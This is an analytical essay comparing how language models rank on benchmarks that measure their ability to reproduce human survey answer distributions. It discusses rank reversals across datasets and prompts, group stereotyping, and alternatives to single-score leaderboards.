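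Qwen removes about 32% of the uniform guess's error on both splits, while o4-mini removes 30% on the population split and 41% on the grouped split. This doesn't establish that o4-mini is better at telling groups apart, because the splits also contain different questions. The grouped split comes entirely from five opinion surveys, while the population split includes jokes, gambles and personality tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure also rises, from 41% to 49%, even though its score falls when it has to predict one group instead of everyone on the same question. The survey questions must therefore be easier for it in other ways, and the same could be true of o4-mini. Scoring o4-mini and Qwen on the population split's survey questions alone would show whether the gap comes from the groups or the questions.

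### Differences between datasets

Scores vary much more between individual datasets than between the two splits. The best models score about 60 on OpinionQA but often below 0 on conspiracy beliefs, Machiavellian attitudes and ratings of jokes. They also do worse on choices, such as gambles and moral dilemmas, than on stated opinions. Hu and colleagues connect this to other researchers' finding that a language model's stated values don't always match its actions. They suggest that scores on conspiracy beliefs and Machiavellian attitudes may be low because safety training prevents models from representing views that their developers discourage.

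However, part of this spread comes from how SimBench computes its score. Hu and colleagues also ran a regression on about 208,000 single-question results, which estimates each dataset's effect on the error (total variation distance) after adjusting for the model and how divided people were. Compared with Afrobarometer, a survey they name among the models' successes, the error was 0.097 lower on the gambles and 0.024 lower on conspiracy beliefs. Models therefore score poorly on these two datasets even though their raw errors are fairly low. This can happen because the score compares a model with a uniform guess, which probably does well when people choose between two similar gambles.

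Models do badly on the jokes by either measure. In the same regression, which controls for how evenly people's ratings are spread, error on the jokes was 0.110 higher than on Afrobarometer. The even spread of ratings is therefore unlikely to be the only reason models score badly on jokes.

These results show how hard each dataset is, which affects the order of models only if a dataset is harder for some models than for others. The clearest case Hu and colleagues report is GPT-4.1's unusually high score on authoritarian attitudes, but most models otherwise follow much the same pattern. The scores by dataset appear only in a chart of the top five models, so the analysis of variance can't be repeated on them with any precision.

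### How disagreement changes the order

Whether a base model or its tuned version ranks higher depends on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 such pairs and found that the tuned version's lead shrank steadily as the normalised entropy of people's answers rose from 0 (full agreement) towards 1 (an even spread). The correlation between lead and entropy was −0.94, and the lead reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8.

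An entropy of 0.8 isn't unusual. It corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24% on a yes-or-no question. A benchmark of questions that divide people more evenly than this would tend to rank base models higher, and one with questions that have a clear majority answer would rank tuned models higher.

The published regression shows how the order of one pair changes. As entropy goes from 0 to 1, a base model's error falls by 0.245 and a tuned model's rises by 0.100. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference between the base model's error and the tuned model's is

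$$\Delta(H) = 0.296 - 0.345H$$

where $H$ is the entropy and 0.296 is the estimated difference when everyone agrees. At an entropy of 0.5, the tuned model's error is lower by 0.12. At 1, the base model's is lower by 0.05. The two are level at 0.86. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the same calculation gives a crossing point of 0.67, so on questions with an entropy of 0.75 this regression would favour the base version of OLMo and the tuned version of Llama.

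The correlation of −0.94 makes the pattern look more exact than it is, because it is calculated from averages over many questions, which hide most of the variation between questions. For single questions, the regression explains only 17% of the variation in error, even though it includes the model, the dataset and the entropy. Entropy is therefore a good guide to which version will do better on a large set of questions, but a poor one for any single question. The comparison also uses a different estimator for each version, so some of the pattern may come from the estimators rather than from tuning.

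### Newer models on two surveys

The 2026 study *When Synthetic Users Fail* allows a similar check on newer models. The researchers gave four models 10 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS) and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS), with about 100 real respondents per question. Each prompt described one respondent by traits such as age, education and political views, and asked for either that person's answer or the probability of each answer. The researchers pooled the results and compared them with the human distribution using Jensen–Shannon divergence.

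| Model | GSS, single answers | GSS, probabilities | WVS, single answers | WVS, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |

On both surveys, Llama 3.1 8B, by far the smallest of the Llama models here, ranks first of the four with single answers and last with probabilities. Its last places are unreliable because 57% of its probability answers on the GSS and 85% on the WVS were unusable. This problem doesn't affect its first places, which are based on single answers.

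This model probably does well with single answers because it is less consistent. On the GSS, it predicted individual respondents' answers with 50% accuracy, the lowest of the four models, while the others scored 56% to 59%. A model that gives varied answers for similar people will often be wrong about individuals, but its pooled answers will be more spread out, like those of a real population. If this is the reason, its low divergence doesn't show that it models the respondents better.

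With the prompt style held fixed, the order changes less between the surveys. For single answers, Llama 8B is first and Haiku last on both, while Sonnet and Llama 70B swap second and third place. For probabilities, Haiku leads on the GSS and Sonnet on the WVS, although 40% of Haiku's WVS answers were unusable. In an analysis of variance on this table, differences between the models' means account for 1% of the variation, and the interaction between model and condition accounts for 8%. Leaving out Llama 8B reduces the interaction to 3%, still more than twice the share of the remaining models' means. The exact shares mean little because the larger divergences on the WVS dominate the calculation, but no model appears consistently better than the others.

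Small changes to the prompt can also matter as much as the choice of model. Reversing the answer options changed 10.8% of Haiku's single answers on the GSS, while running the same prompt twice changed only 2.6%. The reversal also raised Haiku's accuracy at predicting individuals from 58.7% to 60.6%, a gain as large as its original lead over Llama 70B. The researchers tested this only on the two Claude models, so they can't say whether it would have helped Llama too.

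### Matching the whole sample but not its groups

The order of models changes again when they are ranked on how well they capture the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* measures this with $\eta^2$, the share of the variation in answers that a trait such as political views accounts for. It is 0 if knowing a person's group doesn't help predict their answer and 1 if the group determines the answer. The paper's stereotyping index is the model's $\eta^2$ minus the human $\eta^2$, so it is positive if the trait accounts for more of the variation in the model's answers than in real people's.

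Political views account for about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For views on gender roles, the figures are about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models.

A model can exaggerate differences between groups this much and still match the whole sample. Suppose 60% of one party and 40% of another agree with a statement, and the parties are equally large. A model that predicts 90% and 10% is off by 30 points for each party, but its overall figure of 50% is exactly right. On the GSS with probabilities, Sonnet and Llama 70B match the whole sample about equally well, with divergences of 0.017 and 0.016. But Sonnet's median stereotyping index is 0.104 and Llama's is 0.031, so Llama would be the safer choice for comparing groups.

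Some of the exaggeration with single answers arises because a model that gives the majority answer for every member of a group turns a small majority into unanimity. Asking for probabilities should avoid this. Doing so lowered the index for Llama 70B on both surveys, but raised it for Sonnet on the GSS, from 0.081 to 0.104. Sonnet must therefore be overestimating how much the groups differ, as well as failing to vary its answers within each group.

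These errors would mislead someone looking for the group that holds a view most strongly. With single answers, Sonnet picked the wrong group in 50% of cases on the GSS and 72% on the WVS. It also tended to more than double the real gap between groups.

### Orders that hold across conditions

Some patterns hold despite these reversals. GPT-3.5 ranks last of five models on OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA with either kind of prompt, whether the models state percentages or write out sequences. This is true in all eight conditions, although it trails Llama by only 0.001 in one of them. On the questions about books, it ranks first in three of four conditions. The subject of the questions therefore predicts GPT-3.5's rank better than its overall average does, and a user with political questions can rule it out with some confidence.

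Larger models also usually rank higher among tuned models that state percentages. On both of SimBench's splits, error falls with each increase in size for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Llama's overall score rises from about 0 with 8 billion parameters to 17 with 70 billion and 28 with 405 billion. But in SimBench, the Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters are statistically tied, and the base version of Llama with 70 billion parameters scores slightly lower than the base version with 8 billion. When models give single answers, the smallest Llama in *When Synthetic Users Fail* beat a much larger one on both surveys.

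General ability may explain much of this. Across eight models, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the SimBench score and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects. The correlation with a test of advanced mathematics was only 0.48. Eight models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, and a correlation between overall scores doesn't show which of two similarly able models will do better on a particular dataset.

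The effect of a method is often more consistent than the order of the models. Just as examples always helped when models stated percentages, asking for probabilities instead of single answers lowered the divergence in all eight comparisons in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, and by a factor of four or more for every model except Llama 8B. On the GSS, the choice of prompt made a larger difference than the choice of model, since the worst result with probabilities (0.023) was better than the best with single answers (0.056).

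## Whether a single score misleads

The case against ranking models by a single score has four premises:

1. A model's results differ widely between conditions.
2. The differences change which model a user should choose.
3. No user faces the average condition.
4. A fuller report would serve users better.

If all four are true, a leaderboard that gives only the mean leads some users to choose the wrong model when a more detailed leaderboard would have helped them. The evidence for large differences is good, but the rest of the argument depends on what the user already knows and what they have to decide.

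### Real differences and noise

Claude 3 Opus's error for stated percentages is nearly twice as high on the books with a label as on OpinionQA with examples. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also found large differences when the researchers changed how they prompted a model and how it chose its tokens. One model scored 0.188 on a distance measure called MSD when it reasoned step by step and always chose its most likely token, which is more than the distance between respondents in the US and Iran. The same model matched people much better in another set-up. Qwen's distance ranged from 0.041 to 0.199 across set-ups, though the paper describes this model as relatively stable.

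A defender of the single score can reply that part of any such difference is luck. The leaderboard mean has a margin of ±0.006, compared with roughly ±0.02 for one condition on GlobalOpinionQA, so users who look up their own condition exchange a precise number for a noisier one. How much weight the condition's own result deserves depends on the size of the real differences compared with the noise:

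$$w = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}} + \text{SE}^2}$$

The best estimate of a model's error in one condition is a weighted average of the observed error, with weight $w$, and the error predicted from the model's average and the condition's difficulty, with weight $1 - w$. For stated percentages, the interaction between model and condition has a standard deviation of about 0.029. The standard error of one result is about 0.012 on GlobalOpinionQA and 0.005 on OpinionQA, so $w$ is about 0.85 and 0.97, respectively. A user whose study resembles one of these conditions should therefore rely mostly on the result for that condition.

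Scores on small datasets are less reliable. GPT-4.1's high score of 61.9 on authoritarian attitudes comes from only 22 SimBench questions. If these vary as much as the benchmark's questions do overall, the margin of error is about 23 points either way, and the model's average should be given much more weight than this score.

### Two researchers choose a model

Suppose two researchers are choosing between Opus and GPT-4 for the same study of how Americans will answer new political questions. One has no earlier survey data and can give the model only a group label. The other can also give it the group's answers to five related questions.

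| | Leaderboard mean | Label only | Label and five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.181 | 0.179 |

Both researchers would choose Opus if they used the leaderboard. If each used the results for the matching condition instead, the one with related questions would still choose Opus, but the one with only a label would choose GPT-4. Each model's lead in its condition is well beyond the margin of error. Choosing by the leaderboard therefore raises the expected error of the researcher with only a label from 0.181 to 0.238, or by almost a third, and makes no difference for the other.

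The better model also depends on the estimator. If the researcher with related questions wanted the model to write out 30 simulated answers, GPT-4 would be the better choice, with an error of 0.204 compared with Opus's 0.248. Even the matching condition is only an approximation, because the published errors average over six groups. They don't show which model predicts Republicans better, for example.

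The leaderboard does better across all six conditions than it does in this example. Picking one of the five models at random gives an average error of 0.249. Always using Opus, which ranks first on the leaderboard, lowers it to 0.226, and using the best model for each condition lowers it to 0.209. The last figure is slightly too low because the same results were used to choose the models and to score them. Choosing by the single score therefore gives a little more than half of the possible improvement. Much of that comes from avoiding GPT-3.5, and among the other four models the share falls to about 43%.

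A single score is most useful for screening out weak models. Ten of the 45 models in SimBench score below a uniform guess, and few users need a breakdown by dataset to rule those out. GPT-3.5 ranks first only once, on the books with a label, but this is hardly a counterexample because a uniform guess does better there.

### Users who face a mixture

A single study never takes place under the average condition, but an organisation that chooses one model for a year of studies does face a mixture. Its expected error with model $m$ is

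$$E_m = \sum_c w_c\, e_{mc}$$

where $e_{mc}$ is the model's error under condition $c$ and $w_c$ is the share of the organisation's work done under that condition. This is an average, so the objection to averages as such fails here.

The leaderboard's equal weights are still hard to justify. On American political questions, GPT-4 is the better choice for an organisation if more than 37% of its studies lack past answers to put in the prompt. That share may be well below 37% at a polling company with decades of data and well above it at a university department that studies new topics.

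### Evidence for a common ability

For users who can't say which conditions they will face, the best argument for a single score is that it measures a general ability, which should carry over to untested questions. Hu and colleagues calculated five correlations for the same eight models, including one of 0.94 between SimBench and MMLU-Pro, using results from developers' reports and public leaderboards.

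| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with SimBench |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 0.86 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between responses | 0.71 |
| OTIS AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.48 |

They conclude that predicting people depends more on broad knowledge and reasoning than on conversational skill or narrow problem-solving. That's plausible, but they tested only eight models. The usual approximation gives 95% intervals for the correlations of 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and −0.34 to 0.89 for the mathematics test, so even the order of the correlations is uncertain. Larger and newer models also tend to do better on most tests, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly across a mixed group of models without measuring the same ability.

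Another of their results fits the idea of a common ability less well. Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet extra reasoning lowered its SimBench score from 40.8 to 39.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning step by step makes a model's predictions too rational, since people often answer by rule of thumb. If so, some of what helps a model on exams makes it worse at predicting people's answers.

A perfect correlation with MMLU-Pro would be a weak argument for the SimBench score, because anyone could then rank models by MMLU-Pro instead. The reason to run SimBench would be to find where a model does better or worse than its general ability predicts, and averaging the results removes that information.

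### Progress on one number

Hu and colleagues also value a single score because it makes progress measurable. With 20 separate results, people could disagree about whether this year's models are better than last year's. Most earlier studies tested one or two models on a narrow task, so their results were hard to combine. The researchers hope a shared benchmark will speed up work on simulation, as they think MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, did for language models in general.

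A score with fixed rules also stops developers from choosing which result to advertise. For stated percentages, Opus, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each rank first under some condition, so their developers could truthfully advertise any of them as the best. This is a serious objection to replacing the mean with a table, but not to publishing both.

Developers who want a higher average will work on the tasks that raise it most easily. In SimBench, a gain of 10 points on each of the five large opinion surveys would add about 6.5 points to the overall score, while a gain of 50 points on the joke dataset would add only 0.5. A developer could reasonably ignore the jokes, and a rising score would then be poor evidence that the model is getting better at simulating people generally.

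A different shortcut is possible with the book ratings. If Opus had assigned every rating a 25% probability whenever the prompt contained only a label, its lead over GPT-4 would have grown from 0.002 to more than 0.01. Its error would have fallen, but its answers would no longer show that anyone preferred one book to another.

Meister and colleagues caution against blindly optimising their metric and warn that "a one-size-fits-all metric may be more harmful than helpful". This is their reason for offering no test of when a system is safe to deploy, not a rejection of their own leaderboard. A score can be good enough for deciding which model to try first and still be a bad basis for replacing a survey.

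### Results by group and condition

The most direct remedy is to publish the scores that make up the average. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows what this can reveal, using a test set with 90 data points from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets everything right for A and everything wrong for B has an accuracy of 90%.

Meister and colleagues weight groups equally, which would lower that figure to 50% and make the failure much easier to notice. Equal weights help less when there are many groups. A model with an error of 0.20 for 18 countries and 0.60 for a nineteenth has an average error of 0.22, which looks ordinary. Meister and colleagues recommend reporting results by group, partly because models exaggerated how much Democrats read, but their own tables average over groups and separate results only by dataset and steering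 method.

Such reporting needs enough people in every group. Barocas and colleagues give the example of Gender Shades, a study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Women with darker skin made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two existing datasets, so its researchers had to build their own. Surveys usually record people's sex, age and politics, which saves some work, but small groups raise the noise floor. If 1,000 people answer a question with four equally popular options, the floor is 0.02 for the whole sample and 0.11 for each of 24 combinations of age, party and sex.

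Evaluating models by group also raises ethical concerns. Barocas and colleagues point out that datasets recording group membership can harm the people in them, and that some people may not want such an evaluation. Publishing only group totals reduces the risk of harm, but somebody still has to hold the individual records.

Reporting more results also raises the chance of a false finding. If two models are equally good on 20 datasets, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible disparities, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis chosen in advance and account for other factors that affect performance. Most published tables of errors by group are exploratory. For example, a model may have a higher error for one country than another because people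 in the two countries answered different questions. Comparing the countries on the same questions would rule out that explanation.

### Ranges and worst cases

Printing the lowest and highest errors beside the mean takes very little space. Opus's entry would be 0.226 (0.146 to 0.285) and GPT-4's would be 0.229 (0.179 to 0.319). Readers could then see that the difference between the means is tiny compared with the differences between conditions. But the researcher who has only a label still couldn't tell from these ranges that GPT-4 is the better choice.

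The highest error should also be reported with the error of a uniform guess, because dividing by that baseline reverses which of the two models has the better worst case. The number of conditions in which a model does worse than a uniform guess would be a more useful addition. It is two of six for GPT-3.5 and one of six for each of the others.

Another drawback of ranges is that testing a model under more conditions can widen its range but never narrow it, so the most thoroughly tested model may look the least reliable. Ranges can be compared fairly only when every model was tested under the same conditions.

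### Rankings for a stated use

An evaluator could publish one ranking for researchers who have past answers and another for those who don't, or let users enter their own weights. Meister and colleagues have already published the numbers needed to do this for their five models. The main drawback is that users have to know what their work will look like and decide which tested condition is closest to it. Someone studying attitudes to vaccines in a country outside the benchmark would have no close match, and a ranking labelled "for surveys" could give them too much confidence.

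*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) explores a more automatic version of this idea by adjusting existing benchmarks to reflect stated preferences between models. The data cover 4,364 models and 52 tasks. But the researchers simulated the preferences with reward models, which predict the responses a judge would prefer, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about real users. The equivalent for distributional alignment would be to learn weights from many completed studies, which few organisations have.

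### Pluralistic leaderboards

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, keep a single ranking but try to make its top places useful to people who want different things. Their proposal concerns which chatbot responses users prefer, and involves no matching of survey answers. Their main example is LMArena, a website where people choose between two responses without knowing which models wrote them. The site turns these votes into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $x$ a quality score $\theta_x$ and assumes that

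$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_x - \theta_y)}}$$

whoever is voting. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley–Terry puts a first and f last. A user who tries the top three will be happy if they belong to the majority, but anyone in the minority will find only their three least favourite models.

Haghtalab and colleagues want rankings to be locally stable, meaning that no more than $1/k$ of users prefer any single lower-ranked model to all of the top $k$. The Bradley–Terry ranking fails at $k = 3$ because 40% of users, more than the allowed third, prefer f to a, b and c. Moving f up to third place solves the problem because every user's favourite is then in the top three.

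To build such a ranking, their algorithm picks a small set of models that represents many users well. It then sets those users aside, picks a smaller set for the remaining users, and repeats this until the combined set is large enough. The researchers run the procedure for sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models, and list the new models from each set in turn. A simpler version adds one model at a time.

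The mathematical guarantee is too loose to help with most leaderboards. Ideally, the share of dissatisfied users would be at most $1/k$, but the guarantee allows about 16 times that for a single set and about 64 times for a full ranking. A limit of $64/k$ has no effect until the list has more than 64 models.

The practical case therefore rests on simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models from LMArena and simulated users whose preferences clustered around the rankings for 20 kinds of prompt. When users within a cluster agreed closely, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the stability test for the top four and top five. Both versions of the new method passed for top lists of every length. The simulations show that the problem can arise with realistic rankings, but not how often it arises in practice. The new method also has to choose each user's next comparison based on earlier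 votes, so nobody can simply run it on votes a website has already collected.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a set of winners instead of a ranking in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. They start from maximal lotteries, a voting method that gives candidates probabilities rather than ranks, and find that it can favour models that do very badly on some tasks or for some groups of users. Their robust version gives more reliable guarantees across the people who judge the responses.

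An evaluator could apply the stability test to distributional alignment by treating the six conditions as voters. Meister and colleagues' leaderboard for stated percentages passes, with Opus and GPT-4 as the top two. GPT-3.5 is the only other model that beats both under any condition, and it does so under one of the six, while the test for a top two allows three. But a good shortlist helps only people who can try the models on it and see which works best. A researcher with no survey data has no human answers to compare the models' answers with, and so has to rely on the published error for the matching condition.
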